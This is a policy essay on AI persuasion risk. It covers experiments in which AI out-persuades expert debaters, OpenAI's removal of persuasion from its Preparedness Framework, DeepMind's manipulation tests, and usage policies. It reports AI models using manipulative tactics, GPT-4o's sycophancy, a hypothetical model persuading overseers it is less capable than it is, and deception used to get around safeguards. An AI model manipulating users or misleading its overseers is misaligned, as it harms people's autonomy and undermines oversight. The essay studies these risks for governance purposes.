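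To reach the Beta's medium level, a model only had to match ordinary human persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, against experts. The preprint, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and a later revision added follow-up results. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

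In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers measured how much each group of persuaders changed participants' views compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
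|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 paid online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

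The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers won up to £1,000. Even with these advantages, no individual's estimated result in the first two experiments was better than the AI average.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then moved people by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

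The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. The groups of people and versions of the AI that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

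So the AI won mainly because it could give people far more information, which doesn't require unusual insight into human psychology. The experiment's rules may have widened the gap. Nobody could copy and paste, though a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. But AI does write faster than people, so its advantage in text probably doesn't come only from the experiment's rules.

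Speech could be different, because even a fast speaker can't say 300 words in a second. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human fits this explanation, though OpenAI tested a much older model and used a different method.

The participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

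By the Beta's standards, these models are well past the medium benchmark of a conversation with a randomly chosen person. The study doesn't show that they have reached high, because persuading someone in a private chat, even as well as a champion debater, isn't equivalent to being a country-wide change agent. It also doesn't come close to showing critical, which requires persuading "almost anyone" to go against their interests. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. That is a striking result for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but 48% is far from "almost anyone", and agreeing with a policy in a survey rarely goes against a person's interests.

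### Attitudes, actions and harm to society

Arguments about AI persuasion often fail to distinguish between changes in what people say in surveys, changes in what they do, and harm to society as a whole. Researchers have measured changes in survey answers thoroughly, but they have measured changes in behaviour only where little was at stake. They haven't measured harm to society as a whole.

The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about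 7p and Claude by about 21p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The money was real, but nobody could lose more than a pound. Someone who gives away 21p of an unexpected bonus might not set up a monthly donation, let alone change their vote. The voter study doesn't settle the question either, because voting intentions are still survey answers. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment on political actions, such as signing petitions. It suggests that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and that packing a conversation with facts works less well when the aim is to get people to act.

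Most of the effect on attitudes fades. About a month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

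The remaining 1.9 points show that some people's attitudes did change for months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But the effect on society also depends on how many people have such conversations. If a campaign held one with 1% of the electorate, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, the average attitude across the whole electorate would move by about 0.02 points. A campaign could achieve more with the same effort by focusing on undecided voters in a close race, but it would still need them to agree to talk about politics for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reach often matters more than persuasiveness for mass influence.

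The developers of popular chatbots already have that reach. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of their conversations are about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

The effect of one conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of a hundred. Repeated conversations might add up or keep an opinion from fading, or people might learn to discount what a chatbot tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future research. The net harm also depends on what AI persuasion replaces. A chatbot that replaces a misleading leaflet could leave a voter better informed, while one that reaches somebody who would otherwise have heard no campaigning adds a new influence. Researchers don't yet know how often either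 happens.

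## Why did OpenAI drop persuasion, and does its reasoning hold?

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion, both in a single paragraph of version 2. The first is that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI says it contributes to these through, for example, its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. The second reason is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in a framework that OpenAI reserves for severe harms. Much of the paragraph describes what the company does about persuasion outside the framework, including its ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

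OpenAI never says which of the five criteria persuasion fails. In its announcement of version 2, it gave no reason for dropping persuasion and only listed how it would handle the risk from then on. It was more open about the other categories it rearranged. It moved nuclear weapons to the second tier because of physical barriers and classified information, and it tracks AI self-improvement because it considers the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", which are three of its criteria.

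The wording of version 2 suggests that OpenAI based its decision on severity. The sentence that rules persuasion out cites the footnoted definition of "severe harms", which sets a threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which cover capabilities that fail the criteria but still have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". If persuasion had merely seemed too hard to measure, OpenAI could have put it there. The simplest explanation for leaving it out of both tiers is that OpenAI didn't expect it to cause harm on that scale.

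### Could persuasion kill thousands of people?

To meet the "plausible" and "severe" criteria, persuasion needs a causal pathway to severe harm. OpenAI had sketched one in the Beta, where it expected a High model to have dramatic effects on elections and a Critical model to be a weapon for controlling nation-states. Governments command armies and set health policy, so anyone who controls one can cause thousands of deaths. Persuasion could also cause thousands of deaths without control of a government, for example if a campaign talked millions of people out of a vaccine during an epidemic.

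The counterargument is that many human decisions separate a persuasive model from any of these deaths. In the election example, the model has to win over enough voters to change the result, the new government has to do something disastrous, and courts, legislators and officials have to let it. Researchers haven't shown that AI can do even the first. Opinion shifts in their experiments mostly faded within months, and a campaign would still have to get voters to talk to a chatbot. Severe harm through fraud would also be hard to cause. At $1,000 a victim, criminals would have to cheat 200 million people to cause $200 billion in losses.

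This is a good reason to think that persuasion is less likely than a biological weapon to cause a catastrophe. But the "plausible" criterion requires only a pathway, with no minimum probability. Persuasion could meet it even though current models have small effects and no such catastrophe has happened. OpenAI sets its thresholds for models it doesn't have yet, and it says in another footnote to version 2 that net new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

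OpenAI also accepted a vaguer pathway for AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that category by saying that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Faster research doesn't kill anyone directly, so if that pathway is enough, it is difficult to see why an election swung by AI isn't. The harm only has to reach thousands of deaths for a category to qualify, and a bad government can cause that many. This holds even if runaway AI research would be worse than a bad government, as OpenAI could argue, because people might lose control of AI altogether.

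Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, objected, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children", to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. OpenAI didn't design the framework for individual tragedies, but these could add up across hundreds of millions of users. Version 2 leaves open whether such a total would count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts deaths and losses "arising from a single incident", but the definition of severe harm in version 2 has no such limit, so read literally it would include thousands of separate deaths.

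### Did the tests measure the danger?

OpenAI's own persuasion tests would not have met its "measurable" criterion. A model could do very well at conning another model or at replying to Reddit posts without being able to affect an election.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name because his employer hadn't authorised him to speak, defended the removal partly on these grounds. He said manipulation is hard to evaluate before release, and he considered it more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that AI will help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A model that is good at this might be equally good at spreading the theories, and a test of persuasive skill alone wouldn't show how people will use it.

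Biology has the same problem, since a model that can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure helps students as well as terrorists, but OpenAI still tracks biological capabilities. The more important difference between biology and persuasion is how well experts can connect a test result to harm. If a model can get a novice past the obstacles to making a pathogen, experts can say roughly what the novice still needs to do to kill people, whereas nobody can say how many points of attitude change it takes to produce a disastrous government.

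Persuasion probably failed the "measurable" criterion in April 2025, at least if OpenAI meant the tests it already had. The criterion also allows for tests that OpenAI could build. But in the announcement, OpenAI described the Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations", and it clearly didn't have those for persuasion.

But OpenAI also makes some areas Research Categories partly because they "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Poor tests can therefore explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the first tier, but not why it didn't make persuasion a Research Category, the second tier. Mowshowitz asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, to assess the company's argument, and it recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a Research Category. That recommendation was right, though a chatbot's opinion is hardly evidence for it.

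### Is cheap persuasion new?

Propaganda is much older than AI, and governments could sway whole populations with the tools of 2021. If "the outcome" means a misled public, persuasion isn't net new.

The criterion also covers who can bring about the outcome and at what cost, and persuasion meets that part of it. Suppose a campaign wants to have a fifteen-minute conversation with each of a million voters. That would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time for a year. A national party could have organised this in 2021 with paid staff and volunteers, but one person working alone could not. A chatbot would let one person do it, provided that the voters agreed to talk.

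Persuasion may still be worth tracking even if the groups most likely to try to swing a national election, such as large parties and foreign governments, already have the staff and gain the least from AI. The same is true of biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks largely because of what AI could do for novices.

### Is there time to undo the harm?

Mowshowitz concludes that the only technical explanation for excluding persuasion is the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. The footnote on severe harm suggests that OpenAI had a different reason, but he is right that persuasion seems to fit this criterion poorly. Changing a country's opinions usually takes time, and opponents can respond to propaganda as it spreads. Voters can also remove a bad government at the next election. In the experiments, most of the effect of a conversation wore off on its own.

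Persuasion that fades can still do harm, because people can act on a belief before they lose it. If a voter's opinion drifts back in December, the vote they cast in November still counts. Someone who sends money to a fraudster or gives away a password may regret it the next day but be unable to reverse it.

It is also unclear which event counts as "the outcome". If it means the deaths themselves, persuasion easily meets the criterion, since death is immediate and permanent. But so would every other threat that kills thousands of people, and the criterion would exclude only economic damage and some injuries. To be of much use, it has to apply to an earlier event, such as the release of a pathogen or a shift in public opinion, and depend on whether anyone can still prevent the deaths that would follow. There may be very little time to do so after a pathogen is released, but months or years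 after public opinion shifts. On this reading, OpenAI has a reasonable case for excluding most kinds of persuasion.

Mowshowitz doubts that people would use the time to step in, since the AI may have already persuaded those who would have to. A model at the Beta's Critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't at that level. This is nearly true by definition, because such a model can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. It might be able to convince other AI systems too.

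His further claim that the problem would begin well below that level is harder to accept. The effects in the experiments faded, which suggests that people who have talked to an AI once remain open to other influences. The experiments didn't cover people who talk to the same persuasive system every day for a year. His claim could be right for them, but he offers no evidence for it.

### Whose problem is it?

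OpenAI is right that persuasion needs "systemic or societal" solutions, since no single company can teach people to recognise manipulation or regulate campaign spending. But that is no reason to stop tracking persuasion, because OpenAI combines public measures with its own safeguards for the risks it does track. At the Critical threshold for biology, it says it will contribute to pandemic preparedness and halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, it promises to support better defence policies and protect its models.

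The public measures that OpenAI mentions also address only part of the problem. Provenance records can show that a photograph or video came from an AI system, but they do little about persuasion in a chatbot conversation, where the user already knows they are talking to an AI. Participants in the 2025 election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences.

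Mowshowitz thinks responsibility for persuasion should depend on how persuasive the model is. He agrees that society at large and other teams at OpenAI should deal with it at the Beta's medium level. But he doesn't think OpenAI should get to "pass the buck" for a model as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, and he thinks society couldn't cope with one at the Critical level. This division makes sense, because society can't prepare for a system that persuades almost everyone, including the people responsible for the preparations, and only the developer can measure such a system before anyone else uses it. Mowshowitz also argues that a company has to start tracking a risk long before it becomes a problem, which he calls "the whole point" of such a framework.

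Several other people commented on the removal in Goldman and Kahn's article, though not all of them objected to it:

- Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, mostly described the change. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules on how it develops models and how people use them. He added that AI's persuasive capabilities in politics were "still a contested issue".
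- Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called "downgrading deception" a mistake as language models become more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but gave no evidence of that.
- Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was concerned about the timing. She said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

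Etzioni's wording matters because OpenAI kept deception in the framework, as a way for a model to get around its safeguards. It left out, among other things, a model that changes people's minds with a large number of mostly accurate claims.

Bogen's concern fits the facts better. OpenAI's models had already reached medium, the highest risk level at which they could be released. But high was a long way above that, and OpenAI hadn't reported that any model was close to it. The timing justifies wanting a fuller explanation from OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid a result.

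### The case for handling it after release

Defenders of the removal have some good practical arguments, one of which is that it lets OpenAI focus. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told Axios that the company wanted to shift its efforts towards safeguards against the most severe risks. Every Tracked Category takes up staff time, since OpenAI has to maintain a threat model and run tests for each release within the framework's scope. If one set of tests consists of chatbots trying to trick each other into handing over small sums of money, the people running it could probably do more good working on preventing biological weapons. This is a reason to keep the list of categories short, but whether persuasion belongs on it still depends on how dangerous persuasion is.

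Persuasion is also hard to attribute to one model. An influence operation might write its posts with one company's model, translate them with another's and pay people to spread them. If OpenAI held back its best model, the operation could switch to a slightly worse one, so holding it back achieves less than it would for a capability that only one company has. But version 2 already has a rule for this situation, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release, and the company could have applied it to persuasion too.

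OpenAI made its strongest argument a year later. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says that many of the risks from harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations", for example monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. (A later passage says only that they "may be".) A test before release shows what a model can do in one conversation. After release, investigators can see what customers are doing with it, and might notice forty accounts telling the same false story in five languages. They can then close those accounts without taking a persuasive tutor or health adviser away from everyone else.

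Monitoring has gaps, however. OpenAI can see what happens on its own systems, but it may not know what happens to a text after a customer copies it to another website. Monitoring also works best when there is a malicious customer to catch. Closing accounts doesn't help if a model manipulates its users without being asked to.

More importantly, a company can both monitor a risk and track it. In version 2, OpenAI lists "usage monitoring" among the possible safeguards for its Tracked Categories, including detecting people who try to misuse a model for biological or cyber attacks. Testing a model first would show investigators how much damage a customer could do before being caught.

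### What Google DeepMind did instead

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz complained that similar frameworks at other companies had never included it. Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to the list of severe risks in its own framework. A representative told Axios that the laboratory had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

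Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, puts a model at the level for harmful manipulation if it meets three conditions:

1. It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people.
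2. It can do so in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified.
3. It is reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind has to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal governance body must accept the case before the company can release the model externally. OpenAI no longer requires this kind of check for persuasion.

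The company labels the level "exploratory", calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and says it may change its assessment substantially. Version 3.1 added lower levels, meant to catch less extreme dangers earlier, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI systems that escape human control. It added none for manipulation, so the framework has no formal stage at which a moderately manipulative model would require extra precautions.

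Google DeepMind also considered the two features of persuasion that seem to favour OpenAI's decision: the "lower velocity of harm" in manipulation scenarios and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. But it used them to decide how strictly to protect a model against theft, and concluded that they weighed against measures that would greatly slow innovation. It still recommended the same security level for manipulation as for biological and cyber risks. A company can evidently accept that persuasion causes harm more slowly and that society can resist it, and still test for it.

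It is less certain whether the tests are good enough. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, one talked to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, and one talked to a model without those instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and looked at what people did, for example in a simulated investment or a choice of dietary supplements. They also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics, and found that the models did so most when told to. This count also shows whether a model manipulates people without being asked to, which OpenAI's old tests largely missed.

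The models were least effective on health topics, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. This makes a single persuasion grade, like the one in the Beta, hard to justify. A company would have to test finance, health, politics and other subjects separately, preferably on people, and few could repeat studies of this size for every release. Such testing would fit badly with OpenAI's preference for automated tests, though version 2 also allows slower studies.

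King presents the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also warns that behaviour in experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can check whether a model understands a dangerous laboratory technique without making a pathogen, but to find out whether it can talk people into ruining themselves, they would have to let it try. King says the laboratory is still exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically.

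Google DeepMind has shown that a company can define a threshold for manipulation, test a commercial model (Gemini 3 Pro) for it, and attach conditions to the result. It hasn't shown that its tests can detect when a model becomes capable of severe harm. Persuasion would therefore have fit well as one of OpenAI's Research Categories.

### Which premise carries the decision?

OpenAI's decision depends mainly on its judgement that persuasion won't cause severe harm. Weak tests, or the argument that persuasion's effects are slow and reversible, would have justified moving it to the second tier, but only doubt about the severity of the harm explains why OpenAI left it out of both tiers.

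This premise is strong for the models of 2025, and the later experiments mostly support it. AI can now out-persuade champion debaters in a text chat, but the effects are modest and fade, and nobody has connected them to harm on anything like the scale OpenAI requires. The premise is weak as a judgement about what persuasion could become. OpenAI had described a level at which AI would be a weapon for controlling nation-states, and it has never explained why it stopped believing in that danger or why it no longer needs to watch for it.

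OpenAI's position in 2026 makes the omission harder to defend. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, though partly to comply with the law and with a much lower threshold of harm. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks it covers there, but not of manipulation, and says its approach "remains exploratory" because the area is so new. Yet it had been grading its models for persuasion since the Beta and had tested thousands of people in 2024. If OpenAI still considers the area too new to assess, it has no firm basis for ruling out severe harm and good reason to keep studying persuasion under the Preparedness Framework.

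## What governs persuasion at OpenAI now?

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it pointed to the Model Spec, its rules on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
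| Model Spec | OpenAI, which trains its models to follow it | During each conversation | No, OpenAI releases models that don't yet fully follow it |
| Usage policies | Everyone who uses OpenAI's services | Mostly after OpenAI detects a breach | No, but OpenAI can cut off the user |
| Investigations and threat reports | Nobody | After misuse has begun | No |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Before and after release | In principle, but it has no threshold for manipulation |

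### What the models may say about politics

OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Model Spec by authority. Root-level rules rank highest, and nobody outside the company can override them. OpenAI's own adjustable settings rank next, followed by instructions from developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models), instructions from users, and defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests it.

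OpenAI put political manipulation at the top of this ranking early on. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec included the rule "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists it among the platform rules, the level that OpenAI later renamed "root". The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the 27 October edition, also include a broader promise that OpenAI won't allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. The promise covers every deployment, including other companies' products.

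On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The additions relevant to persuasion address models that slant their answers to please the person asking. Users and developers can still ask for a particular point of view, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear.

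In one of the new examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The good answer gives the views of the decision's supporters and critics, while the bad one begins by complaining about the court's conservative majority. This example fits Mowshowitz's objection that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who asks every week for the best arguments on one side and never asks about the other.

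The new text also covers unsolicited advice. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has made. This is a sensible boundary between informing people and steering them, though a model still has some influence over the result when it chooses which considerations to raise.

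These principles protect users better from a model's own guesses than from whoever sets the model up. In the large persuasion experiments, researchers told a model which position to argue for, much as a developer could. To stop a propagandist from doing the same, OpenAI has to rely on the red line and the rule on political manipulation, which will often be hard for a model to apply. A model has access to only one conversation at a time, so it can't detect whether a million others are under way. It can more easily detect that a message is "targeted", such as when someone requests an appeal to young mothers in a marginal district. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an argument to its recipient added very little to its persuasiveness, while packing it with facts added a lot.

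OpenAI concedes a version of this point for spam and scams, which it says it handles mainly "at a system level" because the violation lies in how people use a text after the model writes it. With most propaganda, too, the violation lies in how people use the text.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's models haven't followed the political rule especially well. *SpecEval* (2025) checked answers from 16 models against the published rules of their six developers. GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the main comparison, the same model wrote and judged the answers, so a human judge might have scored them differently. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, but it said in October 2026 that its current models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

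OpenAI runs one relevant test, an evaluation of political bias that it introduced in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes it as a measure of whether models stay objective on political topics. The test can reveal a model that leans to one side by default, but it doesn't measure how far the model could sway someone if a customer told it to try, which the old persuasion grade was meant to assess.

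### What campaigns may do with ChatGPT

The usage policies apply to customers rather than models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people. They also ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from taking part). Customers who break the rules may lose access, and can appeal. The changelog for the new version lists restrictions on training rival models, protections for children and several other subjects, but no change to the rule on campaigning.

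OpenAI bans political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines narrowly as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to all users, including people with no connection to an official campaign.

| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Internal memos, plans and research summaries | Campaign emails, texts, robocalls and social media posts |
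| Drafts of speeches and scripts that a person will deliver | Messages tailored to individuals or groups for distribution, even if a human reviews them first |
| Analysis of data for budgeting, policy or operations | Deciding which voter should receive which message |
| Brainstorming slogans for someone to use | Public chatbots that talk to voters or donors |
| Accessibility, cybersecurity and compliance work | Fake endorsements, testimonials or comments |

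The ban on public campaign chatbots matters most, because it covers the method that worked best in the experiments. One person who set up a chatbot to talk to a million voters would clearly break the rules. OpenAI still prohibits the kind of mass persuasion its old category partly covered, though it no longer measures how well its models can do it.

But most of the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues concerned policies, which the definition of campaigning doesn't mention. A pressure group might build a chatbot that argues for higher defence spending without naming any candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI could still treat that as lobbying or manipulation, but the article explaining the campaigning rule doesn't specify what counts as lobbying.

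OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests it may loosen them later. It can also grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" in the usage policies. Its only example concerns national security and law enforcement, and OpenAI doesn't say whether campaigning could qualify for an exception.

The Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's enforcement of an earlier version of the ban. Using an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription, it produced personalised advertisements relevant to the US election in about five minutes, and concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its policies. The test shows that the model didn't refuse, but not whether OpenAI would have caught someone who made thousands of such advertisements. OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since then, though its election post doesn't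 say what share of misuse it catches.

Outsiders who want to repeat such a test could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI allows it. The usage policies permit research and the evaluation of models but ban "unsolicited safety testing", and checking whether ChatGPT will write illegal propaganda could count as either.

OpenAI added some preventive measures for the 2026 elections. It does not allow political advertisements on its platform, and when someone asks for a picture of election interference, the system draws a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. It is also adding an invisible watermark, SynthID, which can survive a screenshot. The cartoons and watermark make fabricated evidence less convincing, but they do not affect written arguments.

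### What investigations can find

Since February 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports on the misuse it detects, including covert influence operations. Its investigators look for patterns across accounts, and the company restricts or closes those that break its rules. The reports don't require anyone to act, but they show platforms, journalists and governments how propagandists use AI.

OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes some evidence on reach. In an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", for example, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others that the same people had made in the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concludes that AI-written content doesn't seem to have been decisive and that the popularity of the accounts that posted it probably mattered more. In a scam it calls "Date Bait", targeted advertising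 seems to have brought in much of the audience.

This supports OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion after release. If one post succeeds and a nearly identical one fails because of who published them, a test of the model's writing would miss the main cause. This also suggests that social media companies can do more than OpenAI to limit this sort of propaganda.

The view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds, though. Even if 50,000 views came from 50,000 different voters, that would be 0.1% of an electorate of 50 million, and most of them would probably have scrolled on. The figures also cover posts rather than conversations, and conversations were considerably more persuasive in the experiments. And OpenAI can count only the operations it has found, so its report would leave out any that worked well because nobody noticed them.

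Monitoring has a bigger gap when OpenAI releases a model's weights. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, customise and run on their own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe both as text-only, which doesn't limit their use for written persuasion. OpenAI can't see what a group generates with these models on its own computers, and it can't stop the group by closing an account. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that extra training can make even a small open model much more persuasive. OpenAI can therefore withhold a dangerous capability only before it publishes the weights, and it has no persuasion threshold to apply at that point.

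### Flattery and emotional reliance

A model can also influence its users without anyone asking it to. In spring 2025, soon after publishing version 2, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model's ordinary behaviour could strengthen whatever a user already believed, without any customer breaking a rule.

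Sycophancy differs from the persuasion in the Beta, which was about getting people to adopt a new belief or act on it. But it can also do harm by affecting what people believe. Someone who thinks their family is plotting against them may need a friend to disagree, and they won't hear that disagreement if they talk to a chatbot that keeps agreeing instead.

OpenAI addressed this danger in the October 2025 Model Spec by extending the root-level section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. In one example, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The model should acknowledge the experience and gently explore other explanations. OpenAI marks an answer that confirms the belief as a violation.

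The second addition, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even when they see it as a companion. It includes examples about loneliness and relationship advice. This section is also at root level, so a company that sells an AI companion can't instruct the model to ignore it. The company may still have a commercial reason to want attached customers, so the protection users get depends heavily on how reliably the model follows the rule.

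OpenAI has since written separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified what counts as an appropriate relationship between a model and a teenager. These rules of conduct partly address Courtney Radsch's objection that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, but they do not restore the risk category whose removal she was criticising.

OpenAI also later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before a release. This is the clearest exception to its general preference for dealing with influence after release. In early 2025, OpenAI had listed emotional reliance among the things its persuasion tests failed to capture, so the company has since found a way to test at least one part of what it had called hard to assess.

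The new tests check whether a model encourages an unhealthy attachment. A model could pass them all and still be excellent at political persuasion, so they don't restore the old category. A bad result gives OpenAI a reason to fix or delay a model, but the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold and requires no safeguards for emotional reliance.

OpenAI can also withdraw a model when something goes wrong after release. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had meant only to change the length of the model's answers. The episode had no known connection to persuasion, but it shows that monitoring can lead the company to act on a model as well as on its users. Such monitoring depends on a signal that software can count. A user who is growing attached to a chatbot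 may be satisfied with it and may never type anything that triggers a flag.

### How the law brought manipulation back

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI therefore has to consider a subject closely related to persuasion, which it had stopped tracking. It publishes its approach in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU.

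The document defines harmful manipulation as a risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. This is narrower than the Beta's persuasion category in one way, because an honest and very convincing argument wouldn't obviously count as distortion. But it puts elections, which were central to the Beta's high level, back in a document about severe risks.

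OpenAI also uses a much lower bar for severity than in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework:

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | More than 50 deaths |
| Economic harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in damage or losses |
| Must one incident cause it? | No such condition | Yes, for these figures |

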